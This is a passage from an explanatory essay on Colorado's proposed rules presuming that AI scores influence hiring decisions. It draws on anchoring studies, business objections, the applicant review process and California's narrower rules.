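An employer can rebut the presumption by showing that the manager independently reviewed substantial information other than the output and had enough time, authority and expertise to do so. These are sensible signs of a serious review, but a manager could meet all of these conditions and still choose a different candidate because of the score. In Schroeder and colleagues' study, annotators took longer when they saw suggested labels but still moved towards them. Experienced radiologists who could see the whole mammogram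 did much worse when the suggested category was wrong.

The Colorado Attorney General's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) was closer to the experiments on timing. Its factors for deciding whether an output was trivial included whether the decision-maker reviewed the output before deciding and whether she saw the primary evidence or only the output. An employer that records the manager's choice before displaying the score would have dated evidence on the first factor.

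Business groups think the presumption goes too far. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, asked the state to narrow it to the standard in the statute. That standard depends on whether an output affected the outcome, while the presumption depends mainly on whether someone looked at it. For example, Dror and colleagues' fingerprint examiners saw scores that made no measurable difference to their decisions.

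A rejected applicant cannot find out what the manager would have done without the score, but a large employer could hide the scores from a random half of its recruiters and compare their choices. Putting the burden of proof on the employer gives it a reason to collect that evidence. A small employer with ten vacancies a year could not run a useful trial and would have to rely on records of its reviews.

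If a covered tool influences a rejection, the employer must explain the tool's role within 30 days. The applicant can then ask for a human review. The employer must finish this review within 45 days, and AI "may not assist" in it. Some applicants therefore get a decision from a reviewer who makes it without seeing the tool's recommendation, although a reviewer who knows about the first rejection may still anchor on it.

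The presumption has not yet been tested in practice. In early December 2026 the rules were not yet final, and a court had suspended enforcement until two weeks after it rules on a challenge by the AI company xAI, according to Staney. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and organisations have 60 days to correct a violation.

California's rules for automated decisions also take effect on 1 January 2027. Zweifel-Keegan explains that they apply only where software substantially replaces human decision-making. They do not apply if a person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. The hiring manager in Colorado's example would probably meet all three conditions, so her employer would have no duties to applicants under the rules, however much the score had swayed her.
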